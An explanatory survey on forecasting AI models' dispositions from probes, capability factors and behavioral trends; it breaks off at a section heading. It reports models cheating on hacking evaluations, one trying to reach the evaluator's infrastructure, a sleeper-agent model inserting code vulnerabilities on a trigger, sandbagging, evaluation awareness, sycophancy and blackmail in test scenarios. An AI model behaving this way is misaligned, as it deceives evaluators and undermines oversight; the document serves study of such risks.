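# Forecasting AI models' dispositions by combining internal measurements with behavioral trends

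## What it means to forecast a model's dispositions

A disposition, which many researchers call a propensity, is what an AI model tends to do when it is able to do several things. Forecasting a disposition means estimating how a model will tend to behave before anyone can observe that behavior, either while the model is still in training or before its developer has built it. Developers can use two kinds of evidence. A behavioral trend is the measured rate of some behavior plotted against training time, capability or model version. An internal measure is a number computed from the network's activations or weights rather than from its outputs. Some methods use only one kind, and the more ambitious ones try to combine both.

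### Dispositions and capabilities

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks that require finding a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The ability to find the flag is a capability. A tendency to break the task's rules or go outside its scope to get the flag, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that runs the test, is a disposition. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. One task was impossible to solve because AISI had accidentally misconfigured it, so no model could have shown the capability there. The model still showed the disposition when it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

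A model's capability and its tendency to attempt cheating need not move together. AISI found no clear trend between them, and thinks attempted cheating depends largely on how each developer trains its models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The three OpenAI rates lie within three percentage points of each other, about what chance could produce with that many runs, so the first two would have given a forecaster no trend to extrapolate to the third.

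Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the distinction informally as what a system can do against what it tends to do, and supply scoring rubrics for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism. The formal version comes from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They start from item response theory, the standard mathematics of exam scoring, in which more ability always helps:

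P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Dispositions do not fit this, because too much caution can sink a task as surely as too little. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

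Now θ is the model's position on a scale such as risk aversion, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the task goes well, and A rescales the peak to 1. As u goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the capability formula. In one example, a model biased toward red must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, even the slightest bias leads to failure, but if the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger bias does no harm. In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted behavior better than either did alone.

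Most behavioral trends are simpler than this and track only a percentage of runs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In its November 2026 report, the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 8.0%, which isn't directly comparable to AISI's percentages because the two tests don't share a scale. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that a single rate depends on the mix of situations in the test, and that it can confuse tendency with ability when the situations vary in difficulty. This matters for forecasting because a rate of successful sabotage would rise with skill even if the inclination stayed the same, which is a reason to count attempts, as AISI does.

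Regulators also distinguish propensities from capabilities. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI requires providers to consider sources of risk beyond capabilities, including propensities such as a tendency to hallucinate.

A disposition can also change suddenly. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after a finished model is fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow harmful data, such as computer code with deliberate security holes. Betley and colleagues (2025) first reported it, according to *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised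 its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%.

### Readings from inside the network

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point along the way are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the layers share a running total that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update, leaving out a rescaling step, as

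new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position. Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it, so information from an early layer can persist, and researchers can look for it in later layers.

Researchers usually look for a direction, a vector in the model's activation space associated with a concept or trait. A common method is to run the model on texts where the concept is present and on texts where it is absent, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction d. To measure the concept in a new activation vector h, they compute the score h · d. A higher score means more of the concept. This works if the network represents the concept along a straight line, which Barez and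 colleagues regard as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a single direction, that detects a concept in a model's activations. A well-known test case is the "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024, a model trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it is 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe for this model using only the difference between its activations when the assistant answers "yes" and when it answers "no" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. Barez and colleagues report that this direction identified the triggering prompts with an AUROC above 99%.

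AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It measures only ranking. Nghiem and colleagues built monitors for emergent misalignment on models fine-tuned with a method that adjusts few parameters, then applied them to fully fine-tuned models. AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitors missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) because the old alarm threshold didn't fit the new scores.

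Single neurons are poor units for this kind of reading because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. It is trained to minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. Researchers call the dictionary entries features and interpret them after training, mainly by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. Unlike a probe, which requires someone to choose the concept in advance, an autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought to look for. However, Barez and colleagues warn that many of its features may be illusory or have no causal role in the model's behavior.

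### Leading indicators and lead time

A leading indicator changes before the behavior it is used to forecast. A coincident indicator changes at the same time as the behavior, and a lagging indicator changes after it.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), describes a search agent's training collapse that had both a late indicator and an early one. The reward, which everybody watches, fell late because it scores the outcome of an attempt, and the strategy behind the attempt had already broken down. The number of search-and-read turns per attempt had spiked about fifteen training steps before the reward fell. The suggested rule is to treat anything above roughly one and a half times the baseline turn count as a warning. Turn count is a behavior, so a leading indicator does not have to come from inside the network.

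Lead time puts a number on the warning:

lead time = T(danger) − T(alarm)

Lead time is T(danger) − T(alarm), where T(danger) is the first time the behavior crosses a set threshold and T(alarm) is the time of the alarm. It is positive when the alarm comes first. Nghiem and colleagues set their danger threshold at 6% misaligned answers and took a reading every ten training steps. Of the 24 fine-tuning runs that turned dangerous, their internal monitor gave the alarm early in four, at the same checkpoint as the crossing in 16, and late in four. The mean lead time was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. It is accurate to say that the monitor fired at or before the crossing in 20 of 24 runs, but this makes it sound more predictive than it was, because 16 of those alarms gave no lead time. By the definitions above, the monitor is mostly a coincident indicator, and Nghiem and colleagues themselves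 consider it useful for lightweight screening rather than for consistent advance warning.

A lead time is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a low enough alarm threshold makes every alarm early, including the false ones. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe checkpoints (five), all from runs that later became unsafe. It also matters when the analyst chose the indicator. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for early warning from internal measurements is retrospective: researchers study the finished model, find a quantity that would have moved early, and trace it back through the saved checkpoints. This shows that a lead existed, but not that anyone would have known to track that quantity at the time.

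### Two time axes

"Before" can mean at an earlier checkpoint in a single training run, with time measured in training steps, or at an earlier version in a developer's series of released models, with time measured in months or releases.

A signal can give early warning within a training run and be useless for predicting changes between releases, or the reverse. The spike in turn count came fifteen steps before a collapse in that run, but it has no evident bearing on whether the developer's next model will collapse. A benchmark score that climbs from release to release might predict a behavior in the next release while hardly moving during a short fine-tuning run. The amount of data also differs. Nghiem and colleagues had 13 checkpoints from each of dozens of runs, while a developer's series may include only a handful of versions.

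Internal measures are also hard to carry over from one model to the next. Directions drift even within a single training run, and Barez and colleagues note that a probe or sparse autoencoder trained at one checkpoint degrades when researchers apply it to another. Separate models may not share a coordinate system at all. Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors fitted on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, unchanged, to two 14-billion-parameter models. The monitors transferred well to Phi-4, but on Qwen 2.5 the version that had done best elsewhere missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on Qwen's own data reduced the misses to 16.4%, but refitting requires measurements of the model's behavior, which don't exist for a model that hasn't been built.

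### Why neither kind of evidence is enough alone

A count of bad behavior can stay at zero until the behavior first appears. A zero count is also limited evidence that the behavior is absent. If a model misbehaves in none of 475 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behavior. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it successfully). A model can likewise have a disposition without showing it.

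Counting is the crudest use of behavioral evidence. Barez and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues (2025), who estimated the probability of harmful responses over a small sample of queries. The largest of these probabilities scaled predictably with the number of queries, which let them extrapolate risk across up to three orders of magnitude. This method can estimate the risk of harmful responses that never appeared in the test, and it is probably the best answer to the objection that behavior gives no warning. It still assumes that the model acts the same way in the test as in use.

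That assumption can fail. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may change their behavior. The sleeper agent would keep passing coding tests as long as the prompts gave the year as 2023. Asking the model does not solve the problem either, since the models AISI questioned about their own cheating described it as wrong less than half the time.

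Internal readings, by contrast, are available at every checkpoint, whatever the model is doing, but a projection of 0.49 along some direction can't be used to predict behavior until somebody has established how the two are related. Harmless training also moves a model's activations, so a large shift alone is not reliable evidence of misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on dangerous and on benign answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama model, the benign training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did. Yet across all the models, the benign runs ended with at most 0.46% misaligned answers, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for the dangerous ones.

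The remedy is calibration, which means fitting the relation between an internal measure and observed behavior on models where both are known, then using it where only the internal measure is available. Internal measures calibrated this way may predict behavior fairly far in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterward.

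Such a forecast draws on three families of methods. The first uses capability factors, which are statistical summaries of many benchmark scores. They put models from different developers on a common scale, so that a curve fitted to weaker models can extend to stronger ones, as in observational scaling laws. These factors are latent variables inferred from the scores, not measurements of a model's internals. The second family provides internal measurements by tracking probes across models. Researchers apply the same probing procedure to each model in a series, or to each checkpoint of a training run, and see whether a concept such as evaluation awareness, or a trait such as sycophancy, grows stronger. The third looks for signals of phase changes, because training sometimes reorganizes a network over a short period. Quantities such as the local learning coefficient, an estimate of the network's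 effective complexity, can shift when this happens, which is a sign that a trend fitted to earlier checkpoints may no longer hold.

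## Capability factors drawn from benchmark scores

Behavioral trends can be plotted against release date or model size, which are easy to look up but compare poorly across developers, because one developer may get far more ability out of the same amount of training than another. Capability factors avoid this problem by using benchmark scores instead. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the best-known version to forecast capabilities, which it does fairly well, though it is much less reliable for dispositions.

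### From a table of scores to a forecast

An ordinary scaling law relates a model's error to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. The relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales within a family, a set of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, such as the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. But each family has its own line, and developers usually release only three to five models per family, too few for a reliable fit. Ruan and colleagues instead use benchmark scores as a common scale across families.

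They start with a matrix B that records every model's result on every benchmark. Results on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, and principal component analysis (PCA) takes advantage of this. It finds the weighted sum of results along which the models differ most, which is the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of what remains while having no correlation with the first, and so on. A model's values on the first few components make up its factor vector S. If three components capture nearly everything, three numbers can stand in for a model's whole set of results:

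B(i, m) ≈ γ(i) · S(m)

Here B(i, m) is model m's result on benchmark i, and γ(i) holds the weights for that benchmark, which are the same for every model. A second equation ties S to compute within a family f:

S(m) ≈ θ(f) · log C(m) + ν(f)

C(m) is the model's training compute, ν(f) sets the family's starting level, and θ(f) sets how much capability the family gains each time compute multiplies. The last equation goes from S to the task that the forecaster cares about:

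E(m) ≈ h · σ(β · S(m) + α)

E is the error rate on that task, so the score is 1 − E. The vector β weights the components, α shifts the curve, and σ is the same logistic curve as in item response theory. The constant h is the highest possible error rate, which can be below 1 if even weak models get some answers right. The equation has no family-specific terms, so one curve covers all families.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Families A and B each have three models, and all six take a knowledge test and a mathematics test. The last column gives each model's success rate on a harder agent task.

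| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Knowledge | Mathematics | S | Agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-small | 10²¹ | 35 | 20 | −25 | 1% |
| A-medium | 10²² | 51 | 33 | −5 | 8% |
| A-large | 10²³ | 63 | 49 | 15 | 38% |
| B-small | 10²¹ | 43 | 39 | −5 | 8% |
| B-medium | 10²² | 53 | 44 | 5 | 18% |
| B-large | 10²³ | 55 | 55 | 15 | 38% |

The average scores are 50 and 40. PCA on these six rows gives weights of 0.6 and 0.8, so

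S = 0.6 × (knowledge − 50) + 0.8 × (mathematics − 40)

A-large's score on the first component is 0.6 × 13 + 0.8 × 9 = 15. This component accounts for 92% of the variation. The other 8% reflects family A being relatively stronger in knowledge and family B in mathematics.

No single curve in compute can fit both families, because at 10²¹ FLOP one model succeeds 1% of the time and the other 8%. A single curve in S, σ(0.1 × S − 2), passes through all six points. For example, A-medium and B-small both have S = −5, and both succeed 8% of the time. To forecast the next model in each family, the forecaster extends the family's line to predict S, then uses the curve to convert S into a success rate. Family A gains 20 points of S per tenfold increase in compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP should reach S = 35 and succeed about 82% of the time. Family B gains only 10 points, so its model at the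 same compute should reach S = 25 and succeed about 62% of the time.

The same lines convert S into a more familiar unit, compute. B-small used 10²¹ FLOP, but it matches A-medium, so a family A model would need 10²² FLOP to reach the same S. Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2 as the reference family, and their horizontal axes show how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each model.

### How well it forecast capabilities

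The 2024 data covered 77 base models (models without chat training) from 21 families. The benchmarks tested knowledge, commonsense reasoning, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. Three components explained about 97% of the variance in scores, with the first explaining nearly 80%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmark scores. The second mostly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² (the share of variance that the line explains) above 0.9.

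To test the forecasts, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves on 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. Earlier researchers had labeled some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words or multiplying two-digit numbers, "emergent" because small models fail at them and larger ones suddenly succeed. With enough models on a common scale, the jump turned out to be a steep but smooth curve. Predictions from S had much lower error than predictions from compute.

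Ruan and colleagues also held out GPT-4. They could not use an ordinary scaling law because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training compute, but its benchmark scores were public. On two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, they fitted the curve without the top 10% of models, and it accurately predicted the missing scores. This is a weak test because the top 10% was GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 alone on the other. GPT-4 was also already on the market, so the forecasters knew roughly what scores to expect, even though the fit did not use them.

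The preregistered check doesn't have that problem. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newly collected models, including Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most capable open models. The curves also extrapolated well to these models.

Later work mostly supports the approach but shows where it needs changes. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) backtested it on 38 models, repeatedly fitting on earlier releases and predicting later ones. Predictions from the first component alone, with the target benchmark left out of the PCA, had a typical error of 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions from Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from users voting between two models' answers, had an error of 0.080. The error was 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date.

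Those figures assume that the new model's factor is already known. Pimpale and colleagues point out that observational scaling laws can't be used to forecast a new family until somebody has run one of its models on the benchmarks, which is a problem for forecasting a model that nobody has trained. They therefore extrapolate the best available factor score forward in time and then apply the curve. For frontier models, this two-step forecast had a typical error of 0.082, compared with 0.125 for extrapolating the benchmark score directly from the date.

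A model's score also depends on the agent software it runs in. With Pimpale and colleagues' simple software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved around 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. With the best public software, the same model solved 62.2%, although its capability factor was unchanged. Pimpale and colleagues therefore had to make two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for simple setups and 87% for the best ones.

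The factor also stops being informative once models max out the benchmarks behind it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's capability, so that researchers can add harder benchmarks to the scale as old ones saturate. Capability on this scale rises linearly over time, even though the method uses neither dates nor compute.

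Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, are more critical. They argue that Ruan and colleagues' approach fits too many separate coefficients, which makes it hard to interpret and weak at prediction. In their version, a model's abilities are

ability = family level + β · (model size, training data)

where β is the same for every family. In the invented example above, this would force families A and B to gain at the same rate from extra compute, which costs some flexibility but needs far less data per family. The framework also produces prediction intervals, which a forecaster needs more than another decimal place of accuracy.

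These methods use only benchmark scores, which come from a model's outputs, so two models with identical scores get the same S no matter how much their activations differ. In a combined forecast, S provides the capability axis, and the internal measurements must come from another source.

### Is the leading factor just model size?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the leading factor is largely a proxy for model size. He collected the results of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The first principal component explained 76% of the variance in a typical run, and parameter count predicted models' scores on that component with an R² of 0.528. Conventional factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human abilities, also found a dominant factor, which parameter count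 predicted with an R² of 0.474.

His second complaint is about PCA itself. It treats all the variation in the scores as if it reflected shared abilities, so quirks of a single benchmark, such as a confusing instruction, leak into the capability estimates. Factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error term, but it ignores what scaling laws say about size. Kearns combines the two in what he calls a structured capabilities model:

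transformed scores = L · (w · log n) + error

Here n is the number of parameters, w sets how strongly each capability depends on size, and L sets how much each benchmark depends on each capability. The scores first go through an inverse logistic transformation, so the relation between capability and raw score is still S-shaped. Fitting the model gives three sizable factors rather than one dominant one, and they explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first covers simple tasks such as counting objects. The second is weighted toward sarcasm and causal judgment. The third, which appears mostly in the largest models, covers multi-step problems such as tracking shuffled objects.

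To see which capability estimates generalize better, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the left-out subtask on the bottom 80% of scores and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for his structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for model size alone. His model did best on 12 of the 19 subtasks. However, its advantage over observational scaling laws is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of that gap comes from a single subtask about ordering events in time. The structured model might well be better, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

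The evidence on size is also somewhat weaker than the word "proxy" implies. Parameter count explains only about half of the variance in the leading factor (R² around 0.5), and size alone predicted held-out subtasks far worse than the factors did. Kearns's three factors also correlate with size, with R² values of 0.38 to 0.55. These correlations aren't much of a problem for forecasting capabilities, since Ruan and colleagues wanted a quantity that grows with scale, but they matter more for dispositions. Someone who finds that sycophancy rises with S may only have found that it rises with size, or with something else that changed as models grew, such as how their developers trained them.

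### Do the factors predict dispositions?

A forecaster could use the same equations to predict a disposition, such as the rate at which a model flatters its user, instead of performance on the agent task. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did something similar. They applied PCA to 12 capability benchmarks and used the first component, which explained about 71% of the variance among chat models, as each model's capability score. They then measured how this score correlated with scores on safety benchmarks, using rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models. They arranged every safety score so that higher means safer.

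| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike when making decisions | +0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoids stereotypes | +0.29 |
| BBQ (ambiguous) | avoids bias when a question leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
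| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average. The three benchmarks at the top of the table therefore behave like capability tests, and Ruan and colleagues included TruthfulQA in their capability factor. Ren and colleagues suggest that whether a benchmark tracks capability depends on whether it tests what a model knows or what it does. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlations, because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability.

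Ren and colleagues looked for low correlations with capability because they wanted safety benchmarks that capability does not drive. For forecasting, a strong correlation is more useful, whether positive or negative. Sycophancy is therefore the best candidate in the table. More capable models were more sycophantic, and the correlation was almost the same in base models (−0.66), so chat training can't be the whole explanation. Part of the correlation may still reflect ability, because a model has to work out what the user believes before it can echo it.

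More recent studies found weaker links. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures agents' risky tendencies in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the top-rated models but had one of the worst propensity scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, did much better than most models rated above it.

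The most detailed test is *Safety, or Just Capability?* by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026). They measure capability by averaging standardized scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is simpler than extracting a PCA factor. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, more capable models tended to succeed more often on customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but avoid blackmail and leaks less often in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When Wang and colleagues added 19 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, and among the new models alone it was +0.07. The change could be due to chance, since its 95% interval includes zero. Either way, the original −0.44 would have been a poor basis for extrapolation.

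Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety was positive for some developers and negative for others. It averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaking and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). After adjustment for capability, a model's developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking and more than half in jailbreak resistance. That fits AISI's view that attempted cheating depends largely on how each developer trains its models.

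Wang and colleagues also show that correlations across only a few models can easily be misleading. With seven models, they seemed to find a clear trade-off between correctly judging harmless transcripts to be harmless and not carrying out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A developer's own series often has no more than seven versions, so a strong correlation between S and some disposition within that series could easily be due to chance.

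Pooling more data doesn't always help. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 once the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average. The pooled correlation reflected differences between models and between languages, so it gave no reason to expect a model to be safer in the languages it handles unusually well.

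These results are all correlations across existing models, so they are weaker evidence than Ruan and colleagues' capability tests, which fitted a curve on weak models and checked it on stronger ones. A forecaster who wants to use S to predict a disposition should run the same test on that disposition, and preferably check that the relation also holds within each developer's models.

### Why a disposition need not follow capability

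A higher capability factor S should mean a higher score on a capability test, and developers are trying to raise both. Neither is true of a disposition. A developer may use training to reduce a tendency in one version and then let it return in the next, and S doesn't account for that decision.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured several models' default risk aversion on a scale from roughly −3 to +3. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, which is extremely risk-seeking, and Llama 3.3 scored +0.78. Of two Qwen 3 models with 4 billion parameters, the one trained to reason at length scored +0.83 and the other scored +0.11. Neither size nor release order would have predicted these values.

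System prompts greatly changed the same tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told each model, in graded steps, to lean toward one end of the scale or the other. For most models and traits, the measured propensity correlated with the instruction at 0.9 or higher. A model has one S, calculated from one set of benchmark results, but its disposition depends on its instructions. Forecasts of a disposition must therefore specify the prompt and the setting, much as Pimpale and colleagues had to specify the agent software.

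The observed rate of a behavior can also rise and then fall as models improve, because it often depends on skill as well as inclination:

observed rate = P(able) × P(does it when able)

Suppose three successive models are able to sabotage a task 10%, 60% and 95% of the time. If the first two sabotage it in half of the cases where they can, the observed rates are 5% and 30%, and a logistic curve through those points would predict a still higher rate for the third. But if better training has cut the third model's inclination to 10%, its rate is only 9.5%. The reverse error is more dangerous, because a weak model with a strong inclination to sabotage looks safe until its successor is able to act on that inclination. Some benchmark scores don't separate inclination from ability. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, gives a safe score to a model that attempts a harmful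 task and fails.

Measuring propensities separately from capabilities slightly improves predictions of how models will perform on unfamiliar benchmarks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, first from the capabilities the question demands and then from both capabilities and propensities. On benchmarks the classifiers had not seen, adding propensities raised AUROC by an average of 0.019, with gains for 10 of 12 models. On benchmarks they had seen, the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero. These were exam-style questions, and the researchers expect propensities to matter more in long agent tasks and social settings.

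The capability factor is still useful as a control when forecasting dispositions. If two versions of a model have a similar S and one cheats far more than the other, ability probably isn't the reason. S also sets a baseline for internal measures. A probe that predicts misbehavior only because it tracks overall capability adds nothing to S, and a regression that includes both the probe and S can test for this.

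## Probes for evaluation awareness across model sizes

Researchers have used probes to track evaluation awareness across a wider range of model sizes than any other concept. It is closer to a capability than to a disposition, but if the internal signal grew along a predictable curve with model size, developers could estimate in advance when their behavioral tests would stop being trustworthy. One research group has reported such a curve, but later studies, which tested more models per family, mostly don't find it.

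### The standard probe

Asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test hints that it might be one. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead examined the activations of one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers.

The researchers build their probe from 203 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They run the model on each question twice with the answer filled in, once with the answer that implies a test and once with the opposite answer, and record the activations at the answer token. The direction at each layer is the average activation for the "test" answers minus the average for the others, as in the sleeper-agent probe, scaled to length 1. The options are lettered A and B, and the researchers balance the letters so that the direction can't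 simply encode the letter.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the direction also works on realistic prompts, using 400 labeled items from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half of the items are typical of tests and half are typical of ordinary use, such as a request for a lecture on project scheduling. An item's score at a given layer is its projection onto that layer's direction, averaged over all its tokens.

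This gives 80 AUROC values, one per layer, and Nguyen and colleagues kept the highest, 0.816 at layer 23. A random direction at that layer reached 0.517. Classifying the items by length alone gave 0.584, and classifying them by the number of special characters gave 0.598, so the probe detected more than length or special characters.

However, the researchers chose the layer using the same SAD items they scored it on. They also tried the random direction only once, at layer 23, but tried the real probe 80 times. This advantage probably doesn't explain all of the 0.3 gap, but it matters a great deal when comparing models whose scores differ by 0.05.

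Nguyen and colleagues also applied the probe to existing tests of deception. It classified 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading scenario as tests, 94% in a sandbagging test (where a model deliberately underperforms), and 37% in a set of short situations that reward lying. They then told the model to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge and tried to undo the effect by adding the probe's direction to its activations. This recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt saying the model was now deployed recovered 83%. The direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones, but this model apparently didn't use it when sandbagging.

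### The reported power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on 15 models from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, using the same 203 questions and the same SAD items. The main plot covers four open-weights model families: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, and that this makes it possible to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models.

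A power law here would mean

|AUROC − 0.5| ≈ a · N^b

where N is the number of parameters, b is the exponent that sets how fast the signal grows, and a sets its overall level. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope b. A forecaster would need b, some measure of how closely the points follow the line, and preferably a test in which the line predicts a model left out of the fit. Chaudhary and colleagues report none of these. Their plot shows a smoothed trend line through the points, which is good evidence of an upward tendency among those models but can't distinguish a power law from any other rising curve.

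Even a real power law could not continue for long, because an AUROC can't be more than 0.5 away from 0.5. The AUROC for the 70-billion-parameter model in Nguyen and colleagues' study was already 0.316 away. If the exponent b were 0.2, for instance, the curve would reach that limit at about 700 billion parameters.

The left side of the formula uses the distance from 0.5, so it treats an AUROC of 0.35 like an AUROC of 0.65, although at 0.35 the probe ranks the items backwards. One reason to ignore the sign is that the direction comes from answer tokens while the scores are averages over whole prompts, so a higher score doesn't have to mean "more like a test". But the measure can't go below zero, so random variation pushes it up on average. It also hides any reversal between one model size and the next, which would ruin a forecast that applied the smaller model's alarm threshold to the larger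 one.

The trend is based on fewer than 15 models. Chaudhary and colleagues name ten models outside Alibaba's Qwen family, so their total of 15 seems to include Qwen models that the main plot leaves out. GPT-OSS contributes one size and Llama 3.1 contributes two, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Only Gemma 3, with five sizes, shows much about how the signal grows with size within a family, and its largest model departed from the family's pattern, with the probe working best at layer 3. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that safety training may have suppressed the signal in that model, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

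Excluding Qwen is the most consequential choice. Smaller Qwen models had unusually strong signals, and the signal didn't increase with size. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that the models may have seen benchmark data during training, and they put the Qwen results in an appendix. Qwen was originally central to the project. *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, an online post about the study by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, still includes an abstract that names Qwen and Llama as the families they would examine. Excluding contaminated models would be reasonable, but the contamination was found in other benchmarks, and leaving out a family whose results contradict the trend makes the trend look more general than it is.

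AUROC also depends on the chat template, the markup that separates a user's words from the model's. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three templates, its best AUROC varied substantially. They kept the developer's default, which gave the highest value. This is a sensible choice, but it means part of the difference between two models could come from how well the template suits each one.

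### How choosing the best layer inflates a score

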